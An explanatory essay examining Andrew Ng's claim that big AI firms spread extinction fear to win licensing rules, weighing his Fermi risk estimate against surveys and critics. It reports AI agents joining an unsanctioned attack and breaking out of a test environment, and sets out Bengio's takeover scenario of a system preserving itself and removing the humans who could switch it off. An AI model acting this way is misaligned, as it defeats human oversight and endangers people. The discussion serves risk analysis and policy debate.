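# Andrew Ng's claim that large AI companies promote fear of extinction to win favourable regulation

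## What Ng said in 2023 and the argument behind it

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, says that some large technology companies promote fear of human extinction from AI because it helps them obtain regulation that would hurt their competitors. The claim drew wide attention on 30 October 2023, when the Australian Financial Review published its reporter John Davidson's interview with Ng. In the passage that other outlets repeated most, which appears in Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023), Ng said that some companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said that lobbyists had used this fear as a weapon to argue for damaging laws. By "open source" he chiefly meant open AI models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make them work) anyone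 can download.

Ng co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, and was later chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. He teaches at Stanford, where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was once his student. He also runs AI Fund, a venture studio that co-founds AI start-ups and has more than $370 million in capital, and he campaigns against restrictions on open models. Such start-ups gain from free models and light regulation, so Ng also has a commercial interest in this dispute, opposed to that of the companies he accuses.

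### The warnings and the proposed rules

At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, released a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* for experts and public figures to sign. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Many signatories were university researchers, but the list also included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Inflection AI and Stability AI, and senior staff of Microsoft and Google. No executive from Meta, the large company then releasing its main language models openly, signed the statement.

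The sentence doesn't propose a law, but two of the companies whose leaders signed it had proposed laws earlier that month. On 16 May Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. When a senator asked what he would do first, he answered more bluntly that he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the licence, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023).

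Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, endorsed Altman's call nine days later and filled in much of the detail. Under the scheme in Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a new regulator would license both the training and the deployment of "highly capable" models. A developer would have to:

- notify the regulator before a large training run
- assess the model for dangerous capabilities
- submit it to internal and external testers
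- keep monitoring it after release

The data centres that ran such models would need licences as well. Microsoft suggested starting with a compute threshold, based on how much computation a developer used to train a model, and soon replacing it with a test of what the model could do. It wrote that the rules were meant for a small number of frontier models, not the "rich ecosystem of AI models" around them. Microsoft still supported licensing in September, when Smith (2023), in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, told senators that the company backed the regime that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed.

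Others had connected the warnings with the proposals before Ng did. The day after the one-sentence statement came out, critics argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the industry leaders who had signed it were calling for interventions that "would further cement their power".

On the day Ng's interview appeared, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required developers to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. They did not have to seek permission, so the order was much lighter than the licensing Ng attacked in the interview. *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, a TechNewsWorld article, quoted Ala Shaabana, co-founder of a foundation that supports open AI, as saying that developers would need to get their training "approved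 by the U.S. government", which overstates what the order required. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Regulatory capture

80 Level's *Google Brain Founder* quotes Ng describing what he feared as a "standard regulatory capture playbook" that other industries had already followed. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence makes regulation serve the industry at the public's expense. The classic account is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, and that the regulation then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Stigler listed control over the entry of new rivals as one of those benefits, and occupational licensing was one of his main examples. A licence to train AI models would fit his theory fairly directly.

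Regulatory capture can take two forms, and the difference matters for testing Ng's claim. Ng alleges capture by over-regulation, in which established firms favour strict rules because newcomers can bear them less easily. If a testing regime costs ten million dollars per model, Microsoft can easily pay, while a start-up may have to close. In capture by under-regulation, firms use their influence to keep rules weak or absent. Evidence that AI companies have lobbied to weaken a safety law would therefore show that they seek influence over regulation, but it would not support Ng's account of what they want and would probably count against it.

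### "Lying" and "creating fear"

Many people first saw the interview presented as an accusation that technology companies were lying. The Australian Financial Review used "lying" in its headline, and other outlets repeated it. VentureBeat put the word in quotation marks, as though quoting Ng. Business Insider also used it, then changed its headline to "inflating fears" but left "lying" in the summary.

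Ng does not use the word "lying" in any of the remarks these outlets quoted. He speaks of companies "creating fear" and gives their reason for doing it. This is a serious charge, but a different one. A person who lies about extinction risk must privately believe that the risk is small or absent, but a person can create fear for gain while partly or even fully believing in the danger. Showing that executives lied would require evidence of what they think in private, while evidence about their incentives and lobbying would largely support what Ng is on record as saying. Without a quotation in which Ng uses the word himself, the accusation of lying is best attributed to the headline writers.

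Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) pointed out that Ng also named no companies. The article itself listed people who had promoted the extinction warning, including Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but also Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists who did not run AI companies. Hinton had left Google that spring, and he publicly objected to being included in any such account.

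SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quotes the interview more fully. In it, Ng describes two bad ideas: that AI could make humanity extinct, and that governments should impose burdensome licensing requirements. Together, he said, they produce the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of licensing AI. He told Davidson that thoughtful regulation would be much better than none, but that, given where many countries were heading, "we'd be better off with no regulation than what we're getting".

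### The claim in Ng's own writing

Ng had put the argument in writing five days before the interview came out, in his letter for the Halloween issue of The Batch (2023), the newsletter of his education company DeepLearning.AI. The letter is mostly about harm from the fear itself. Ng reported that high school students were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might lead to extinction and did not want to contribute to that. (The students were taking courses designed by Kira Learning, a company in AI Fund's portfolio.)

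In the letter Ng also wrote that he did not doubt "that many people who share such worries are sincere". He then listed others who had a financial incentive to spread fear: individuals who gain attention and speaking fees, non-profits that raise money to fight the danger, and legislators who attract campaign contributions by acting tough on technology companies. Large companies are not on that list, but in the next paragraph Ng wrote that some of their lobbyists were trying to convince policymakers that AI is so dangerous that large models should require licences. This is somewhat milder than the interview, because it allows that sincere scientists may have started the alarm and companies then found it useful.

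Around the same time, Ng wrote on social media that his "greatest fear for the future of AI" was that overhyped risks would let technology lobbyists get stifling regulations enacted. VentureBeat attributed the sentence to The Batch, but it is not in the letter. It comes from a post by Ng that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, shared, and that ended by directing readers to the Halloween issue. The shared post appears in a collection of LeCun's posts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. It adds little to the argument except that Ng worried more about bad law than about anything else that might go wrong with AI.

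In November, Ng (2023) argued in *Keep Open Source Free!* that companies, non-profits and individuals exaggerate the risks, which "creates cover for legislators" to pass, in the name of safety, rules that hamper open models. He added that some people in the United States wanted to slow open models for a reason unrelated to extinction or market share, which was to keep them from the country's adversaries. That week he also told an audience at the World Economic Forum (2023) that if lobbyists managed to shut open source down, there would be "a lot of losers and a tiny number of winners".

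In the November letter, Ng reported that few of the senior US officials he spoke to thought extinction was a realistic risk, and that the topic tended to produce "eye-rolls". If so, fear of extinction was a fairly ineffective lobbying tool in Washington, where Altman and Microsoft had made their licensing proposals. Ng thought the European Union took the risk more seriously. His account of the officials doesn't rule out that companies tried to use the fear, but it suggests that other worries, such as disinformation and national security, influenced US policy more than Ng implied in the interview.

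Ng made the argument most fully in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, submitted for a closed-door forum that Senate leaders held on 6 December 2023. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists staff of OpenAI and Anthropic among the participants. The chief executives of both companies had signed the extinction statement. Ng's statement puts large companies first among those with an incentive to create hype. He wrote that they wanted regulations that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, making entry hard for newcomers and "locking in their market". Non-profits and individuals follow, as in October, but the list no longer includes legislators, who were now his audience. Ng also conceded that "some people" were sincere, where he had earlier said "many people".

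Ng had objected to licensing in the interview and the Halloween letter. In the statement he also objected to "burdensome reporting requirements" and criticised the new executive order for judging a model's risk by the amount of computation that went into it. He asked instead for regulation of AI applications, more money for government agencies to study the risks, and transparency duties that would grow with the number of people a company reaches, and so would fall most heavily on the largest firms.

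### The argument as premises

Ng never set the argument out step by step, but his statements from these months support the following reconstruction:

1. The risk that AI causes human extinction is negligible.
2. Some large companies spread fear of extinction because they gain from it.
3. The licensing which that fear supports would shut out open models and new companies.
4. Policymakers should therefore reject such rules and regulate applications of AI instead.

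The size of the extinction risk (premise 1) does not depend on anyone's motives. Companies can profit from a true warning, as sellers of smoke alarms do, and they can sincerely warn of a danger that doesn't exist. Ng seems to accept this, since he argued for premise 1 separately in the Senate statement, where he roughly calculated the chance of extinction through an AI takeover as one in ten million over a century.

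The charge about motive (premise 2) could likewise be true even if the extinction risk is real, although "exaggerating" would then be the wrong word. It requires that companies expect to gain from licensing, though they could be mistaken about that. If true, the charge mainly gives lawmakers a reason to discount what AI companies tell them about extinction, but not what they hear from academics who have nothing to sell.

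Whether licensing would shut out open models and newcomers (premise 3) depends on the design and cost of particular rules. Microsoft's blueprint gives Ng some support. It would confine the most capable models to licensed data centres with monitoring after release, and it is hard to see how a developer could meet that condition after publishing a model's weights for anyone to run anywhere. This effect would not depend on the motives of the scheme's supporters. The number of developers affected would depend on where the regulator sets the threshold.

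The policy conclusion (4) doesn't depend on the charge about motive, which made the interview famous. It does require that licensing shuts out competitors or does some other harm, and that its safety benefit is too small to justify that harm. A negligible extinction risk is not quite enough to show that the benefit is so small. Microsoft defended licensing largely by pointing to people who would use AI as a weapon and developers who would underestimate safety problems, and both could cause disasters far short of extinction. Ng partly addressed such risks in the Senate statement, where he argued that building a bioweapon remains hard even with AI's help and that AI which finds software flaws will mostly favour defenders. Someone could accept his view of extinction (premise 1) while rejecting both of these claims.

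## Ng's case that extinction risk is negligible

Ng dismissed the idea that AI could cause human extinction, arguing that people who warn of it can't say how it would happen and that people tend to exaggerate unlikely disasters. He also offered a calculation, which produced his figure of one in ten million.

### "It could happen"

Before writing his Halloween letter in The Batch, Ng sought out people who worried about extinction and asked how they thought AI could cause it. They mentioned a bad actor who uses AI to create a bioweapon, and an AI system that drives humans extinct inadvertently, as humans have done to other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that he couldn't prove AI won't drive humans extinct, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and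 wipe us out.

The complaint was fair to much of what the public heard in 2023. The one-sentence extinction statement, for instance, names no mechanism. But safety researchers do have a more specific answer, and Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, an essay from July 2024, gives a fairly full version of it:

- An AI system as good as the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies. They would speed up AI research, and systems far beyond human ability might follow within months.
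- Such a system might try to preserve itself, either because some person gave it that goal or because staying switched on helps it achieve other goals.
- It would then have a reason to control people or get rid of them, since they could switch it off. Once it could do physical work through robots, it would no longer need them.
- Its developers could not reliably prevent this with instructions. Nobody can write a complete specification of unacceptable behaviour, and a capable system would find loopholes, as good lawyers do.

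One can dispute every step, and Bengio attaches no probabilities to them. Still, this is a mechanism, which Ng's comparison with radio waves lacks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss a similar comparison, with dropping a pencil. Since nobody knows of a plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. If Bengio's account is even partly right, the risks of building very capable AI don't cancel out so neatly. (Ng did argue that AI lowers other risks, such as pandemics, and that policymakers should count this too.)

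Ng and Bengio also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Ng expects those who warn of extinction to show a plausible path to it. Bengio thinks that when the stakes are this high, people who see nothing to worry about need very strong evidence. He gave a rough idea of how strong in October 2025, when he said that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, a remark repeated in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A sound argument that the chance is one in ten million would easily meet that standard, so it matters a lot whether Ng has one.

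More detailed scenarios have appeared since 2023. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers points to a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone and gives example scenarios of each. Gowers is too uncertain to argue for any particular level of risk, but he concedes that his earlier reasons for dismissing it were the ones that come to mind first, and that they have well-known counterarguments.

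### Overweighting unlikely disasters

Ng also argued that imagining a disaster in more detail doesn't necessarily help people estimate its probability. In the Senate statement, he quoted a passage by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about someone estimating the chance of a tsunami in California. The person pictures tsunamis and is then "prone to overestimate the probability of a disaster". Ng wrote that if an AI catastrophe had a 0.0001% chance, people would probably estimate a higher one, and he thought some AI scientists were making this mistake.

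This is a problem for anyone who answers the charge of vagueness with a vivid story. Each added detail makes the story less probable, though it may make it feel more probable. However, the argument depends on the true chance being tiny, which is the point in dispute. It also doesn't show how large a correction to make. The median answer in the best-known survey of AI researchers is 5%, which is 500,000 times one in ten million. A bias about vivid images seems unlikely to account for all of that difference.

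### The Fermi estimate

To correct for the bias, Ng proposed a Fermi estimate, which involves splitting the catastrophe into steps, guessing the probability of each, and multiplying the probabilities. His example has three steps.

- One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Ng imagines a system that someone asks to cut carbon emissions and that decides to remove the humans. He puts this below 1 in 1,000, because advanced systems already know that people want them to obey laws and avoid harm.
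- Other leading systems fail to notice the rogue system or to stop it. He puts this below 1 in 100, because companies, universities and society are getting better at identifying AI risks.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, perhaps through nuclear weapons or by manipulating people who control them. He puts this below 1 in 100 as well, because such weapons have strong safeguards.

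The product is 1 in 10,000,000 over a century, so Ng concluded that this cause would wipe out humanity about once in a billion years. He presented the calculation as hypothetical, meant to illustrate a method "rather than give a definitive answer". He called some of his assumptions debatable and wrote that a more rigorous study would produce a better number. He added that he believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small" regardless, but the statement contains no other quantitative support for that belief.

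The method is sound if each probability takes the earlier steps as given:

P(extinction by this route) = P(rogue) × P(not stopped, given rogue) × P(gains the means, given rogue and not stopped)

But Ng's reasons for the last two numbers describe normal times, not a world in which a leading system has already gone rogue. If one has, its developer's tests missed something. Rival developers train and test their systems in similar ways, so those systems may share the flaw, or at least fail to recognise it. A system that has got past all the others is probably either very capable or weakly monitored, and either would make it easier for the system to get weapons.

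Bengio adds that well-behaved systems might not stop a rogue one, because the attacker can choose a weapon that favours attack. It could develop a pathogen in secret and release it all at once, before the defenders had found a cure. Human armies rarely use bioweapons because the disease may spread to their own side, but that risk would not deter an AI system.

The result is very sensitive to these numbers. Only the top row of the table comes from Ng, and the other two rows are illustrations rather than estimates.

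| Assumptions | Goes rogue | Not stopped | Gains the means | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng's figures | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Later failures much likelier once a system has gone rogue | 0.1% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Rogue systems also more common | 10% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 200 |

The bottom row comes to 0.5%, which is 50,000 times Ng's figure, and none of its three inputs looks absurd.

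It is also unclear whether the figure of 1 in 1,000 applies to each leading AI system or to all of the many that developers will release over a century. If it applies to each system, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 systems goes rogue is about 10%. If Ng meant it to cover all 100 together, he was assuming a risk of about 1 in 100,000 for each, which is a much stronger claim than it first appears.

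The scenario is also only one route to extinction. A person could deliberately give a system a destructive goal, or a system that isn't among the most advanced could cause extinction. The total risk has to include every route. Ng recommended repeating the exercise for other scenarios, but he gave no numbers for them.

The conversion into a billion years assumes that the danger stays the same in every century, but risk from AI would probably peak when systems first become able to overpower people and the methods for controlling them are still new. Converting to years also makes large risks sound remote. For example, a 10% chance of extinction per century becomes roughly one extinction in 1,000 years.

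### The chance that the model is wrong

Suppose that Ng had estimated all three steps carefully. Ord and colleagues point out that a safety calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The second term hardly matters for most everyday risks, but it can easily be the larger of the two when a calculation yields a very small number. For example, if Ng's model has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk of extinction is 1% in that case, the second term is 1 in 10,000, a thousand times his figure. To keep that term down to his figure of 1 in 10 million, with the same 1% risk if the model is wrong, he would need to be 99.999% sure of the model. He was plainly not that sure, since he called his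 own assumptions debatable.

Ord and colleagues argue that an error could also mean the true risk is lower, but only slightly, because an estimate this close to zero has almost no room to fall. The same reasoning counts against extreme estimates at the other end, such as the 99.9% that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

A better objection is that the 1% figure for the risk of extinction if the model is wrong has no clear basis. Ord and colleagues admit that this quantity is the hardest to estimate. Someone who puts it at one in a million can roughly keep Ng's figure, but needs a separate argument for that estimate.

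When physicists assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider might create a dangerous black hole, they gave three largely separate arguments, all of which would have to fail before the Earth was in danger. The safety case for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, had a gap that nobody noticed until the collider had run for five years. Ng offered a single argument, in a field with much less settled theory than physics. Its three steps leave out the possibility that AI systems could design better AI systems, which then do the same. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about what would happen in that case.

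### What AI researchers think

Ng chose to calculate rather than ask experts because he wanted something better than "appealing to authority and taking the average of people's opinions".

The opinions people usually cite come from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In one question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Because the question includes disempowerment, these figures overstate how likely respondents thought extinction alone was.

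In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used that survey as the benchmark for the answers of 241 AI models. The models' median was 10%, but they learned from human writing, so this is hardly independent evidence. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. They could favour that policy for reasons other than extinction risk.

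Only 15% of the people whom AI Impacts contacted took part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused because he thought the questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that the median forecast was also 5% among respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result. It also means many answers were quick guesses, and AI Impacts does not consider the forecasts very reliable.

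UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers said in their own words what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risks. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

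Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton and 20% for Bengio. Two other estimates circulated in September 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% within a decade, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). These figures cover different periods and conditions, and sometimes different outcomes, so averaging them would make little sense.

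Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data support such numbers, and she is largely right. The objection applies equally to Ng's three inputs, which are one person's opinions, although multiplying them makes the reasoning easier to check.

The two approaches can also be combined. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio also multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, but he suggests averaging the product over a range of values, such as those from a poll of experts. Averaging makes a large difference. Someone who is 90% confident in Ng's one in ten million and assigns the other 10% to the table's 1 in 200 should arrive at about 1 in 2,000.

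*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that governments often have to act on expert guesses. For example, the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to draw on either.

### Evidence from 2026

When Ng wrote his statement, there was little direct evidence about how advanced AI systems behave when they act on their own for long periods. Since then, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that many OpenAI agents had joined an unsanctioned attack during an evaluation. This bears mainly on Ng's first two numbers. He thought systems were unlikely to go rogue because they know that people want them to obey the law, but knowing this evidently didn't stop these agents. He also expected other AI systems to raise the alarm, but here many of them took part. Agents that share the same training are a poor check on each other,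 so 1 in 100 looks too low for the chance that other systems fail to stop a rogue one, at least when they are closely related to it.

None of this amounts to a goal of wiping out humanity, which is what Ng's 1 in 1,000 figure refers to. An agent can break rules to pursue a narrow aim without threatening humanity. The attack makes that figure harder to defend but doesn't provide an alternative figure.

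METR's other major finding of 2026 is more favourable to Ng. In October it judged that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, which bears on the chance that a rogue system gains the means to kill everyone. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report similarly found that today's systems aren't capable of making humanity lose control. Common Dreams reported that even Hubinger called the risk from present models low, though he warned about future ones.

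Neither METR finding measures extinction risk. The October judgement does support a low probability that AI has the means to kill everyone, but only for models as they were in 2026, and Ng's estimate covers a century. A risk that is low because systems are not yet capable enough will rise as they improve, unless alignment and safeguards improve too. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

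## The dispute over motive, and other sceptical accounts

Hinton replied on X to Ng's charge that companies spread fear of extinction for gain the day after the interview appeared. He took Ng to be calling the danger "a big-tech conspiracy" and offered himself as a counterexample: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat", as Business Insider reported.

Ng hadn't claimed that companies invented the fear, and a few days earlier he had written that many worried people were sincere. Hinton's case counts heavily against that stronger claim, because he gave up a senior post at Google, one of the companies Ng seemed to have in mind. His departure is also slightly awkward for Ng's account of Google, since a company that wanted to frighten the public would presumably have been happy for its most famous scientist to do so as an employee. But it tells us little about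 whether companies used his warnings to ask for rules that suited them.

LeCun, who sided with Ng, made roughly that point. He told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. He was also milder about the executives than Ng had been. According to VentureBeat, he thought some of them were "genuinely worried about existential risk" but wrong, and that an "unwarranted superiority complex" led them to think AI was safe in their hands and not in the public's. (In the same exchange he praised Meta, his employer, for "not lying" about the risk, then added that "lying" was a big word he hadn't used.)

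On LeCun's account, an executive could be sincere in asking for licences. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous, and trusts mainly himself with it, will want a rule that keeps others out. That rule would also serve his commercial interest, so an outsider can't easily tell whether he is acting from conviction or for profit.

### Belief, gain and cause

Three questions need separate evidence: whether a warning is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the speaker gains from it. Ng also makes a causal claim, that companies warn of extinction because they gain from doing so. Showing that an executive both warns and profits doesn't establish this, since he might have given the same warning even if he had nothing to gain.

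In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI models to protect from competition then, so a wish to shut out rivals probably didn't produce the belief, though it could still help explain why he asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. Ng also has a commercial interest, because his venture studio gains from light regulation. That gives readers a reason to check his arguments, but it doesn't make them wrong or insincere.

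Economists have a standard model of how sincere and self-interested people come to support the same law. In 1983 Bruce Yandle pointed out that two groups benefited when American states banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because the legal shops were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers never had to argue for it in public.

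The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this model to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open source. Andreessen invests in AI start-ups, so he had much the same stake as Ng. R Street, a free-market think tank, later made the argument at more length and stressed that such alliances "need not be cynical". Even if people in a company share the campaigners' concern, the resulting rules will still burden small firms most.

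This version of the charge is more plausible than the one about lying, but it is harder to test, because sincere and cynical executives would behave alike. If it is true, though, companies and safety campaigners should support the same rules, or at least not fight each other over them. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill that many campaigners wanted, which does not fit this prediction well.

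Ng returned to motives a year after the interview, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his letter for the Halloween issue of October 2024. He repeated that companies had pushed governments to burden their competitors and that alarm attracts attention, and he added other incentives:

- Entrepreneurs can attract investors by suggesting that their technology is powerful enough to destroy the world.
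- A company can present its own product as the safe one, and a legislator can pose as a rescuer.
- Some people hope to sell services that help AI developers comply with new laws. Ng alleged that a prominent backer of SB 1047 had a conflict of interest of this kind.

Ng also described how someone might become more alarmist without deciding to deceive. A person gives a mild warning, gets praise, gives a stronger one, and then feels they have to stay consistent. If this is common, many exaggerated warnings come from people who now believe them. Ng offered only his own observations as evidence, and the same process could just as easily make a sceptic more dismissive.

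Later in the letter, Ng wrote that any specific person's motives are "hard to guess", and that he would rather argue about the effects of policies than about the people who support them. This is good advice, but it is in tension with both the 2023 interview and the first half of the letter. A claim about why companies warn of extinction is ultimately a claim about the few people who run them, so it is a weak defence to say that he speculates about groups and not individuals.

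### What technology executives have said

Up to the end of 2024, most leaders of large technology companies played down the fear of extinction, although one would expect them to spread it if it served their companies. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI that rivals humans across the board. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Among the heads of the largest technology firms, only Elon Musk said explicitly that AI might end humanity, although Sundar Pichai of Google spoke of humanity losing control of it.

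Zuckerberg apparently thought warnings about the dangers of AI were bad for business, which is close to the reverse of what Ng described. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he met Musk in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI.

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all acknowledged the risk of extinction by then, so Ng's charge must be mainly about them. Microsoft is an odd case because it published the most detailed licensing proposal of 2023 and its chief technology officer signed the extinction statement, but its chief executive dismissed the danger. The company could evidently argue for licences without him raising fears of extinction.

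Even the leaders who had warned of extinction grew more optimistic. Altman told an interviewer in November 2023 that he didn't expect humanity to die out. He left extinction out of his September 2024 essay on the future of AI, and a month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay of some 14,000 words, mostly about how good the future could be.

None of this clears every individual. Public statements can't settle Altman's motives, for example. A sceptic can reply that his record fits someone who stressed the danger while OpenAI wanted support as a safety-minded laboratory, then dropped the subject when safety got in the way of profit. It also fits a sincere founder whose investors and lawyers prefer reassuring language, or one who changed his mind.

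By 2026 the warnings had returned. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* quotes Altman as writing that "the fear and anxiety around AI is justified", though he was referring to the scale of the change to society, not extinction. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026), asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the idea.

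Ng's claim can explain this, since OpenAI and Anthropic now had a lead to protect. But the employees' letter came after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment, which would also alarm people with no commercial motive. The timing fits both explanations, but slightly favours real alarm.

### Closing the market, distracting and advertising

Other sceptics agree with Ng that companies gain from the fear, but disagree about how. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, said in the 2023 exchange that warnings of extinction were part of a "quasi-religious ideology" that large companies used to promote their products and "shore up their position". According to Business Insider, she and others also believed that hypothetical risks distract people from present problems, such as copyright theft and lost jobs.

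Paul Barrett, who writes on technology policy, gives a fuller version of the distraction account in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (2026). He calls the executives' warnings a "misdirection play" that hides their reluctance to regulate themselves and holds off government oversight. He notes that they tend to ask for national or even global rules, which would take years to agree. Barrett argues that if Amodei really thinks AI should advance more slowly, he should slow down his own company.

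This test is less decisive than it looks, because a company that slows down alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. A sincere executive would therefore also ask for a rule that binds everyone. Barrett's argument is stronger for less demanding measures. For example, a company can isolate its experimental models better without waiting for the United Nations.

Barrett also cites the columnist Brian Merchant, who in 2023 described "doom marketing", in which executives exaggerate how much good or harm AI can do to attract investment and impress customers. Ng also mentioned this motive in his October 2024 letter.

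| Account | Held by | How companies gain | What one would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the market | Ng, LeCun, Andreessen | Strict rules keep rivals out | Companies support binding licences, including when a real bill appears |
| Distraction | Whittaker, Barrett | Present harms get less attention and regulation comes later | Companies talk about distant or global rules and resist rules for current products |
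| Advertising | Merchant, and Ng in part | Products look more powerful | Warnings cluster around fundraising and launches, and most sellers of AI join in |

Ng and Barrett can't both be right about the main purpose of the same warning. Ng alleges that companies seek regulatory capture through over-regulation, while Barrett alleges that they seek it through under-regulation, so a company that fights a strict safety law is evidence for Barrett's account and against Ng's. A company could pursue both aims at different times or with different laws, but anyone who argues this has to say which rule served which aim, because otherwise any behaviour would confirm the theory.

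The advertising account fits the record of the largest sellers poorly. Nvidia's market value grew about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release, while Huang was telling people not to worry. The account is a better fit for OpenAI and Anthropic, which were younger and had to keep raising money.

### Do extinction warnings distract the public?

The distraction account doesn't strictly require a claim about motive. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes and criticises, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that people who blindly believe predictions of extinction will miss risks such as economic disruption. Both make the testable assumption that concern about one danger reduces concern about another.

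*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, one of which included British as well as American participants. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, or how likely and how serious those outcomes would be.

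People who read the extinction headlines thought AI more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They also thought it more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12-point increase was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In every group of the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

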